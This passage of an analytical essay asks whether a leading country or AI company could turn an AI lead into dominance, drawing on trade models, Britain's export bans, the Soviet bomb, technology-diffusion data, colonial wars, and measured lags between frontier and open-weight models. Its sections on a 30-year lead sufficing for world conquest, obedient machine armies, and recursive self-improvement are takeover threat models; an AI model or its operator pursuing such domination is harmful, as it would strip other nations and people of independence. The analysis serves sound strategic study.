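Other countries also depend on the leader. ASML needs American light sources, so the United States could stop it from supplying anyone else. And if one country sold the only highly capable AI, that AI could become its customers' hardest import to replace. Ending trade might then hurt the followers far more than the leader.

### The first years after a break

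Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare note that suddenly ending all trade would cost more at first than later, because workers and machines take time to move into new industries. The embargo fits this pattern, since an index of American industrial production cited by Irwin fell by 17% in 1808. Industries that depended on trade, such as shipbuilding and flour refining, shrank, while the new industries that competed with imports barely grew. The index leaves out small workshops and household weaving, which may have expanded.

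A lower value of θ is a rough way to represent the short run in the formula.

| Trade elasticity (θ) | Loss if 93% of spending is at home | Loss if 73% of spending is at home |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 47% |
| 1 | 7% | 27% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 6% |

Davidson allows that a country could lose two thirds of its output if it stopped trading. For a country that spends 93% at home, a loss that large implies a θ of about 0.07. He therefore concedes much more to his critics than the measured losses require, unless the end of trade cuts off several inputs as hard to replace as ASML's machines.

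Advanced AI might shorten the time a country needs to replace a foreign supplier, but physical work would limit how much. Suppose replacing ASML would take ten years, six for research and design and four for building and testing. AI that made the research and design ten times faster would reduce the total to 4.6 years, and even if they took no time at all, the building and testing would still take four. Reducing the total further would require robots that build factories faster, or simulations good enough to replace most of the testing.

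If other countries grew faster, a country would also fall further behind with each year of delay. If a missing input halted its growth for ten years while others grew at 3% a year, their output would grow by a factor of about 1.3 relative to its own. If their output doubled every year, it would grow by a factor of 24 in 4.6 years. So AI makes dependence less of a problem only if it speeds up the replacement of suppliers more than it speeds up growth elsewhere. A leading country could reduce the danger by stockpiling machines and starting work on substitutes while it was still trading, but its suppliers might notice and cut it off first.

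### Companies, countries and blocs

A company is like a very small, very open economy. If it produced only 10% of what it used, its loss from isolation under the formula would be 37% with θ at 5 and 90% with θ at 1. These figures are only a rough guide because the formula describes countries, but an AI company could not operate without outside chips or electricity. Small states also depend heavily on trade. Belgium, which buys over 30% of its goods and services abroad, would lose 7.7% even in the one-sector model, in which the United States would lose less than 2%.

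A long-run loss of 2 to 8% would be painful for the United States but would not rule out isolation. These estimates mostly leave out a stronger reason to keep trading. In Davidson's model, if the United States stopped trading, the rest of the world would outgrow it unless its own technology were far better.

A bloc that already produces most of the world's output has the least to lose, because its members can keep trading with each other. A bloc of the United States, Europe and Japan would include ASML and most of its important suppliers. It would still need Taiwan's chip factories and a substitute for China's refineries, which process most of the world's rare earth metals. It might also lose its majority. The allies in Davidson's example produce 50.5% of world output, so they would fall below half if the split reduced their output by about two percentage points more than everyone else's.

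Members might also be tempted to leave and become neutral. Serfaty and Stumpner (2026), in *Geoeconomic Fragmentation in a Multi-Country GVC Model*, find that neutral countries typically gain when blocs stop trading with each other. The World Economic Forum instead expects countries outside the major blocs to suffer most, though its report also covers the fragmentation of finance. Serfaty and Stumpner also find that if every country had to choose a side, the Western bloc's size would give it an advantage in attracting new members.

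## What history shows about leaks, catching up and conquest

If a leading country keeps trading, its technology can leave with the goods and people that cross its borders. Britain, the first country to industrialize, spent more than a century trying to stop this.

### Britain's bans on emigration and machine exports

*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists textile laws from 1695 onward. Over the next hundred years Parliament restricted the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, in textiles and metalworking and later in trades such as glass, pottery and paper. In 1799 it extended the rules against enticing workers abroad to cover coal miners. *On Early Technology Transfer*, an article from ERIH, a European network of industrial heritage sites, describes one recruiter, John Holker, a Catholic born near Manchester who worked for the French government for several decades.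 He collected samples of English tools and products and persuaded experienced workers to move to France.

Customs officers had no reliable way to tell a skilled worker from any other passenger. Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler, reached Boston with his tools. According to his 1817 letter to his mother, when American officials asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath, he quoted a line from a satirical poem to the effect that an oath belongs to whoever imposes it.

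Smugglers also shipped heavy machinery through major ports and could buy insurance against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's summary of Jeremy's research. British diplomats rarely identified the offenders. An energetic consul in Philadelphia was an exception. He once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants could not intercept them.

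Jeremy finds that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate freely from 1824 but kept many restrictions on exporting machinery until 1843, so a mechanic could legally go abroad and build some machines that he was not allowed to export.

Britain's water-powered spinning machine was copied in America about 21 years after it was patented, but Britain's economic lead lasted much longer. Richard Arkwright patented the machine in 1769. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 and had copies running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. The United States overtook Britain in total output in the 1870s and in output per person around 1900. Britain's European peers overtook it only between 1945 and the early 1970s, according to Koyama (2026), in *Nick Crafts's "Forging Ahead, Falling Behind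 & Fighting Back"*.

Some of the 21-year lag would probably have existed without any bans. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy's study of the Philadelphia region, finds that market forces and technical constraints, as well as official efforts to help or hinder American firms, shaped what those firms acquired and when.

Britain's failure is also weak evidence that modern export controls will fail. A spinning jenny was a simple machine, while chipmaking equipment contains thousands of parts, many of them advanced products from third countries. Many foreign firms now obey American restrictions because they fear the penalties. However, a thief can copy an AI model's parameters over a network without smuggling a machine.

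### The Soviet atomic bomb

Kokotajlo accepts that Britain could not keep its inventions to itself, but he argues that a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project would. His example of a project that kept a lead is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had spies inside it but did not test its first bomb until August 1949, four years after the first American test in July 1945.

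This lag had more to do with industry than with secrecy. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed it. But Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build the plants that turned it into plutonium. The Manhattan Project had taken about three years, so the Soviet Union copied the bomb no faster than the United States had invented it. A country that stole an AI model's parameters could face a similar delay if it lacked suitable chips, but if it already had enough of them, it could run the model almost immediately.

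Some of the information was public. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb was possible. Days later, the American government published a technical history of the project, from which Soviet scientists learned which methods had worked.

Slater, Fuchs and Holker's recruits had all learned about the technology through their jobs. Past technological leaders depended on people like them, who could leave, talk or accept a better offer. A company whose AI systems did all its research would have far fewer such people, so these cases can't show how quickly its secrets would leak.

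Relying on people also slowed the followers down. France recruited English workers for decades, but it had fewer millwrights, clockmakers and toolmakers who could build the new machines and keep them running. If followers could buy AI systems with these skills, they might copy faster than France did. Replacing human workers with AI could therefore lengthen a leader's head start in research but shorten the time its customers need to learn to produce goods themselves.

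### How long technologies take to spread

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer ones faster.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended this work to 25 technologies in 139 countries. A country can be behind because a technology arrives late or because people use little of it after it arrives, and Comin and Mestieri estimate the two separately. In their model, use of a technology follows a curve that rises quickly at first and then settles into a steadier trend. They infer the arrival date from how far a country has moved along this curve, and they infer the intensity of use from the curve's height after allowing for the country's income.

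Adoption lags averaged 42 years, ranging from 130 years for mechanical spindles to 6 for the internet. On average, non-Western countries used the technologies about 47% as intensively as Western ones. The trend lines that Comin and Mestieri fitted to their estimates imply that the lags shrank over time while the differences in use grew.

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag in other countries | Other countries' intensity of use, relative to the West |
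|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

In 1820 average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times as high. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in the spread of technology explain about 75% of this increase. Much of the widening in the nineteenth century came from technologies reaching non-Western countries later, while most of it in the twentieth came from those countries using them less once they arrived. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why use diverged, and they could reliably estimate how late a technology arrived for only 65% of their country-technology pairs.

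Followers gain on the leaders in any one technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the gap between countries in a typical technology shrinks by about 4% a year, which would halve it in 17 years. Gaps have closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925. But by the time followers have closed much of the gap, the leaders have usually moved on to another technology. The ranking of countries also changes little from one technology to the next.

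The newest technologies may be an exception. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo add mobile networks, electric cars, and solar and wind power to the data. They find an average lag of only two years for 4G, and estimate that developing countries use it 35% more intensively than advanced economies. But their mobile network data count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they have a phone. The data are therefore good evidence that networks spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that poor countries use them as much as rich ones.

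For the balance of power, the speed of the fastest followers matters more than these averages, because the world stays multipolar if a few strong rivals keep up, even if most countries do not. In Comin and Mestieri's data, the average lag was 49 years for the telephone, 36 for cars and 26 for passenger aviation. But a tenth of the countries had the telephone within about four years of its invention, cars within six and passenger aviation within two.

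AI models can reach most countries through the internet soon after release. How much each country uses them could still differ greatly, because use depends on chips, electricity and machines for the AI to control. A government that wanted to slow its rivals might therefore achieve more by restricting their access to this equipment than by guarding the models.

### The Great Divergence and catch-up growth

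During the Great Divergence, when the industrializing countries pulled ahead of everyone else, Britain's share of world output grew eightfold. Davidson uses this as a precedent for a country that leads in AI. But Britain relied on foreign markets to do this. Its income per person rose by 45% between the 1760s and the 1850s, and *Britain Was Too Small*, a post on Hanson's blog, estimates that it would have risen by only 5% without those markets.

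By that estimate, isolation would have lowered Britain's income per person by about 28% by the 1850s. This is several times the loss that trade models give for the United States today, partly because Britain was a much smaller part of the world economy. According to the same post, Britain gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a great deal relative to the rest of the world. So a group of neighbours that copied one another, more than any single country, seems to have pulled ahead in the Industrial Revolution.

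Later followers narrowed the gap, some very quickly. Japan's economy grew by more than 9% a year from 1950 to 1973. South Korea was one of the world's poorest countries in the 1950s and is now rich. China grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades after its reforms began in 1978. An economy that grows at 9% while the leader grows at 3% doubles its size relative to the leader in about 12 years.

These countries bought foreign machines, licensed designs, worked with foreign companies and sold their products abroad. A leader without human researchers could still leak technology in these ways, so these countries' growth is more relevant to AI than the stories of defecting artisans. But they were catching up with a leader that grew slowly. To gain as fast on a leader growing at 30% a year, a follower would have to grow at about 38%.

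Most poor countries didn't repeat this success. Income per person in Mali was roughly a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is now about a twenty-fifth. The Coefficient Giving post on catch-up growth after AI opens with this comparison and bases its ten-year automation lag partly on Comin and Mestieri's data. Their six-year figure for the internet is the average time from invention to arrival across all the countries they studied, but the post treats it as the delay between rich and poor countries. The post then assumes a longer lag for AI because using AI in production requires expensive machines.

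Wages are one reason for the delay. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to run and replaces one worker. An employer in Seattle who pays $65,000 saves $15,000, while an employer in Malawi who pays $2,000 loses $48,000. If the cost of machines keeps falling by half at regular intervals, the lag is

lag = halving time × log₂(cost disadvantage).

A country's cost disadvantage is how many times more a machine costs there, relative to a worker's wage, than in the leading country. If machine costs halve every three years, a tenfold disadvantage puts a country ten years behind. A rich rival with a disadvantage of 1.5 would be only 21 months behind, but an embargo that quadrupled its machine costs would add six years.

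The formula assumes that followers eventually automate as fully as the leader. In an objection printed with the post, another researcher notes that many countries never finished adopting electricity or computers. The countries that did catch up usually started with cheap labour, exported what they made and invested the earnings in machines. If robots make cheap labour unnecessary, poor countries may no longer be able to catch up this way. Germany and China already have factories and capital, so the objection applies much less to the leader's main rivals.

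The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also asks whether AI will cause a second divergence. It notes that many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones over the past 25 years. The European Union's share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, so a large bloc can lose almost half its share without a war or an embargo. Private investment in AI from 2013 to 2024 came to more than $470 billion in the United States and about $50 billion in the EU.

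CADE's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence* says the paper predicts that AI will probably speed up divergence and benefit the United States most. The paper's evidence is less conclusive. It collects estimates that AI will raise output by between 1% and 45%, mostly over about ten years. Even if the United States gained 45% and everyone else gained nothing, its share of world output would rise only from 25% to about 33%. These estimates assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. The paper mentions that AI able to do every human task could bring growth of 45% a year, but leaves that case out of its analysis.

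The paper also promotes Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, and points out that its members' economies have grown more than twice as fast as the G7's. The comparison covers late 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, but the partnership began only in December 2025, so it can't have caused the growth. The economists were writing for an administration that had promised to win the AI race, which is another reason to check their comparisons.

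### Whether a 30-year lead would be enough to conquer the world

Kokotajlo's model of hoarded discoveries uses an estimate of how long an AI project's lead must be, which he bases on a claim about military history. He borrows chess's Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He argues that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have been rated at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. His example is Germany in 1939 against the world of 1910.

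No great power has ever been 30 years ahead of all the others, so the claim compares states that never faced each other. Kokotajlo also guessed the ratings. For example, he puts the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which implies they had a 15% chance of winning.

His best examples are naval. He notes that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that later designs made those ships obsolete in turn. In March 1862, during the American Civil War, the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two wooden Union warships in an afternoon while their shots bounced off its armour. The next day the Union's own ironclad, the *Monitor*, fought it to a draw.

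The new ships were as powerful against old ones as Kokotajlo suggests, but rivals soon had them too. In 1906, Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that outclassed all earlier ones, and Germany launched its first such ship in 1908. The new design also made older battleships obsolete, which reduced the value of Britain's large fleet and gave Germany a better chance to compete.

A fleet that could sink every other ship still could not occupy a continent. In the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, Britain used steamships and guns to defeat China, which had more than ten times its population. Britain took Hong Kong and forced China to open several ports, but it did not try to govern the country.

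Colonial wars on land show that better weapons can produce very one-sided victories, but also that the arms trade can spread those weapons to the countries under attack. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns killed about 10,000 opponents and lost about 50 men. Two years earlier, Ethiopia had defeated an invading Italian army at Adwa with modern rifles and artillery, many of them bought from European suppliers.

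Conquerors also depended on local people. Most of the soldiers in Britain's Indian army were Indian, and in 1857 a large part of that army rebelled. An army of machines that obeyed its owner would remove this danger, so a future leader may be able to do more than the history of conquest suggests. It would also remove the conqueror's need for the labor of conquered people, which has often been a reason to keep them alive.

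According to Kokotajlo, any one of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not resisted, but there were always several leaders, and they "kept each other in check". This balance did little to protect everyone else, and by 1914 Ethiopia and Liberia were the only independent states in Africa. Power can stay divided among a few leaders while most of the world loses its independence.

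The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use that monopoly to conquer the world. It had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, too few to defeat and occupy the Soviet Union, and its government showed no serious interest in trying. In 1946 it proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. This history is a reason not to assume that a leading power will use every advantage it has, although a larger arsenal or a different government might have changed the outcome.

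### Trade and the risk of war

Britain and Germany were among each other's most important trading partners in 1914, but they still went to war. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, note that trade had been expanding for decades before then and that military conflicts were frequent. Between the world wars, trade and conflict both declined. After 1945 trade grew rapidly while conflict became less common, so the long record shows no simple relationship between the two.

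Earlier research was divided too. Martin and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Oneal and Russett, that find less fighting between countries that trade more with each other, but Barbieri found the opposite. Martin and colleagues point out that Barbieri did not adjust for distance, which matters because neighbours both trade more and fight more.

They explain the mixed record by separating trade with a possible enemy from trade with everyone else. In their model, war makes both countries worse off in total, but each knows something about its own strength that the other does not. Each may exaggerate how well it would do in a war to win a better settlement, and negotiations can fail as a result. For two identical countries, their formula for the chance that a dispute becomes a war reduces to

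1 − (c/V)².

Here c is the extra income a country gets in peace, as a fraction of the income it would expect in war. V measures how much each side knows that the other doesn't, and the formula applies when c is no larger than V. If V is 0.5, the chance of war is 96% when peace adds 10% to income, 84% when it adds 20%, and 36% when it adds 40%.

Trade between the two countries raises c, because a war would interrupt it. Trade with other countries lowers c, because each side can replace some of what it would lose. Martin and colleagues tested both predictions against records of military conflicts from 1950 to 2000 and found support for both. They compared the same pairs of countries over time and used several methods to separate the effect of trade on war from the effect of war on trade.

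They estimate that 30 years of globalization raised the chance of a conflict by about 20% overall for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, and made very little difference for more distant countries. Their theory also implies that globalization makes a world war less likely, because such a war would cut countries off from nearly all their trading partners at once.

Most of the conflicts in these data were far smaller than a war between great powers, which nuclear weapons have probably helped to prevent since 1945. The results are therefore uncertain evidence about a contest between the United States and China. Still, they give a reason to doubt that trade in general protects peace, because in the model trade deters an attack only if the attacker could not easily replace it. A leading country that used AI to make its rivals' products at home would weaken that protection, even if its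 total trade kept growing.

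## How far rivals trail the leading AI models

AI developers trail the leader by months, whereas cars and telephones took several years to reach even the fastest followers. This shorter lag seems to favour a multipolar world, but the published measurements cover only released models, and a rival with a good model may have few chips to run it on.

### Measuring the lag

Analysts measure a frontier lag by picking a test score and counting the months between when the leader first reached it and when a follower did. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer.

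The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. The first closed model to score that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025 and scores 153.5. By this measure, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

A small change in Kimi K2.6's score would change its estimated lag a lot. If it had scored two points lower, OpenAI's GPT-5 would already have matched it in August 2025, and the lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch AI's margin of error for the model's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the lag of any single model is a rough estimate, and averages over several models are more reliable.

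Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's estimates for open-weight models, and Epoch AI has also compared Chinese models with American ones.

| Followers | Skill | Date | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Open-weight models | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models | Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
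| Open-weight models | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese models | General | Average since 2023 | 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 |

The longer lags in late 2026 come from tests of particular skills, so they suggest that followers are further behind at some kinds of work than the general index implies. They are not evidence that open-weight models fell behind during the year.

Chinese models trail by seven months and open-weight models by only three or four, even though most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese. One likely reason is that the Chinese average goes back to 2023, when China was further behind and the American company Meta released some of the best open-weight models. A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability. In early 2026 open-weight models trailed by an average of eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI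 released more than eight months apart.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

The measured lag also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. Some benchmarks publish their questions, while others keep them private so that nobody can train a model on them. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models trailed by 4 to 6 months on the public ones and by 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Some developers have probably trained on the public questions or on close imitations of them. But part of the difference may arise because some testers, to keep their questions secret, run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where the models sometimes perform worse.

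### Whether the lag is shrinking

On both the public and the private benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and it has grown since. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own tests, and measures how long open-weight models took to match the first leading model of each era. By the paper's count, this time has halved with each new era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, the Anthropic model that the paper treats as the start of the AI agent era.

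This is good evidence that followers now copy a breakthrough faster, but weaker evidence that they are catching up, because the leader keeps improving. By the time Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Cloutier and colleagues also warn that developers can easily train models to do well on public benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the team's own tests, but the team prefers Fable for daily work.

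Government tests of hacking ability suggest that the gap narrowed after 2025 and then held. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The American government's testers at CAISI judged one of these models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.AI, still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that Moonshot's October model matches an Anthropic model from June on three new tests, and concludes that the gap "has broadly held".

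Followers trailed further on long tasks than on short ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI has fewer tests of this kind and treats them as weaker evidence. If the pattern is real, it matters for the balance of power because research and military planning depend on long chains of work.

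All these figures give the age of the leading models that today's followers can match, but nobody can yet know how long followers will take to match today's leader.

### How followers keep up with less computing power

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could compete. They need something that helps them more than it helps the leaders, because a method that doubles everyone's training efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

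Epoch AI thinks the companies with the most computing power probably innovate faster. Developers spend most of their computing power on experiments, so those with more chips can test more ideas. They can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important advances, including reasoning models. Followers could still invent better methods, because having fewer chips pushes them to use computing power efficiently, and DeepSeek has produced several important techniques.

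Copying is easier than inventing because researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and published results show rivals what is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a follower that instantly understood a new method might still need three months to train a model with it. The leaders can also copy, especially from open-weight models, and they hire researchers away from smaller rivals.

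Distillation especially helps followers, because only they have a better model to learn from. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it has the same effect as multiplying a follower's computing power several times. It also needs fairly little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to pass on much of R1's ability, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

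A small model can learn only a limited amount from a stronger model's outputs. After training on R1's outputs, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with R1's 72%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Followers still have to run costly training in which a model learns by trial and error.

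Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's effective computing power, which counts both chips and better methods. If the leader's effective computing power grows tenfold a year, the follower is about twelve months behind. If distillation then makes the follower's computing power go three times as far, the gap shrinks to 3.3-fold and the lag to about six months. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a developer with far fewer chips could stay within months of the leader, and how its lag could double if distillation stopped working.

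Cheaper chips help followers reach a fixed level of ability but do less to close the gap with the leaders, who can buy them too. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the leading models within a year.

### Chips and export rules

The gap in computing power may be growing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. One of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei built in Inner Mongolia with its own chips, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest American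 one.

In April, Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. It was less sure about the longer run, since China might get better chips by making them, smuggling them in or renting them abroad.

Renting soon became harder. Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required licences for supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

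Suppose Moonshot's models are four months behind the frontier at release, and the frontier advances steadily. With six months between releases, Moonshot's lag grows to ten months before its next model arrives and averages seven. With a year between releases, the lag grows to sixteen months and averages ten. China's best model would trail by less, because other Chinese companies release models in between. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts Chinese models up to nine months behind.

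American developers are also making distillation harder. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the release has been delayed. One of The Business Times' sources blames the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and expects the chip rule to push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways.

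The two restrictions reinforce each other because distillation helps a company make do with fewer chips. A company that loses both has to do more of its own training with less equipment. But the rule is only weeks old, the government can still grant licences, and the forecasts come from anonymous insiders. Chinese developers have also found ways around earlier limits. In late November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times as large.

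### Turnover at the top

No company has kept first place for long. On Epoch AI's index, Google took the lead from OpenAI in November 2025, lost it in December, regained it in February 2026 and lost it again in March. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, and by mid-month it and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places.

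Many of these changes reflect when models are released. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a model every 51 days on average, so the company with the newest model often has the highest score. Some of the differences in early 2026 were only about a point, well within the margin of error.

This turnover is evidence against the idea that a small lead in AI quickly becomes permanent. In Bostrom's terms, none of the three companies has had a head start that would outlast even a takeoff of a few months. But all three are American, and American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023. The competition that keeps any one company from dominating does not stop the United States from leading. If its government took control of all three companies, or only coordinated them, it would have a lead of several months over foreign rivals.

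### Models that rivals cannot see

Release dates can understate how far ahead a leader is. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that if Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable, the widely available version. If a leader waits 114 days and a follower releases its model as soon as training ends, a follower that appears four months behind is actually almost eight months behind. The difference is smaller if the follower also waits. Such delays are not new, so they do not show that the lag is growing.

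Withholding a model slows copying, because rivals cannot train on the outputs of a model they cannot use. Epoch AI warns that leading companies could keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers. Anthropic did something like this in April 2026, when it initially offered Mythos only to a group of organisations that would use it to strengthen their cyber defences.

Some companies that used to publish their models' parameters have also begun to keep some models closed. Epoch AI sees signs that Alibaba is moving towards closed models, and customers can use Qwen 3.6 Plus only through a paid service. Meta, once a leading advocate of open models, kept Muse Spark closed, though it planned to open later versions. Baidu moved in the opposite direction, giving up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1. If Chinese developers closed their best models, China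 would be no further behind the United States, but countries without a leading developer would lose an important source of advanced AI.

Leading AI companies have more reason for secrecy if AI is speeding up their research. The best outside evidence of this so far comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

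*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of Anthropic's current pace of progress ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times its earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. The main analysis may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make its recent progress look too fast. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's progress look too slow in the comparison. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

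Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing this as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company that stopped sharing such details would close one of the main channels through which its technology spreads. It couldn't close that channel completely, because rivals can learn from METR's conclusion alone that using AI for research is worth a large investment.

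Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research AI must be doing to produce this speed-up. A model's ability depends on the computing power used in training and on better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that

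rate of discovery ∝ √(research work × computing power).

If computing power follows its earlier trend, doubling or tripling the rate of discovery takes four to nine times as much research work. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so Cotra suggests that AI now makes each researcher about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally put the gain at about twelve times.

A follower without the leader's best model gets less of this help, so its lag could grow even if it had as many chips. But the leader's gains are limited too. In Cotra's model, ten times as much research work speeds up discovery only about threefold (the square root of ten), because somebody still has to run the experiments. Chips therefore remain a bottleneck for research, which helps the leader against rivals with fewer chips but leaves it vulnerable to whoever controls the chip supply.

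### A steady lag during faster progress

If the leader speeds up, a lag that stays the same in months means a growing gap in ability, as in the catch-up model of Nelson and Phelps. When the leader's pace doubles, a follower six months behind is missing as much progress as a follower a year behind was before. Epoch AI's index suggests that the leading models did improve faster in 2026. The highest score rose by about 9 points in the eight and a half months to April, and by about 15 in the following six and a half. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method in November.

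AISI's finding that the lag has broadly held therefore offers limited reassurance. Followers now copy more progress in the same number of months, but they would have to shorten their lag to keep the gap in ability from growing.

Whether a gap of this size is dangerous depends on how fast progress becomes. Kokotajlo argued that a lead equal to 30 years of the Industrial Revolution might be enough for world domination. China's average lag of seven months would equal that only if progress were about 50 times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution. METR's estimate of a doubling compares Anthropic with its own recent past, so it doesn't directly show whether progress is that fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation leads to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, in less than a year.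 METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time. The extrapolation assumes that the speed-up compounds, which one year of data cannot establish.

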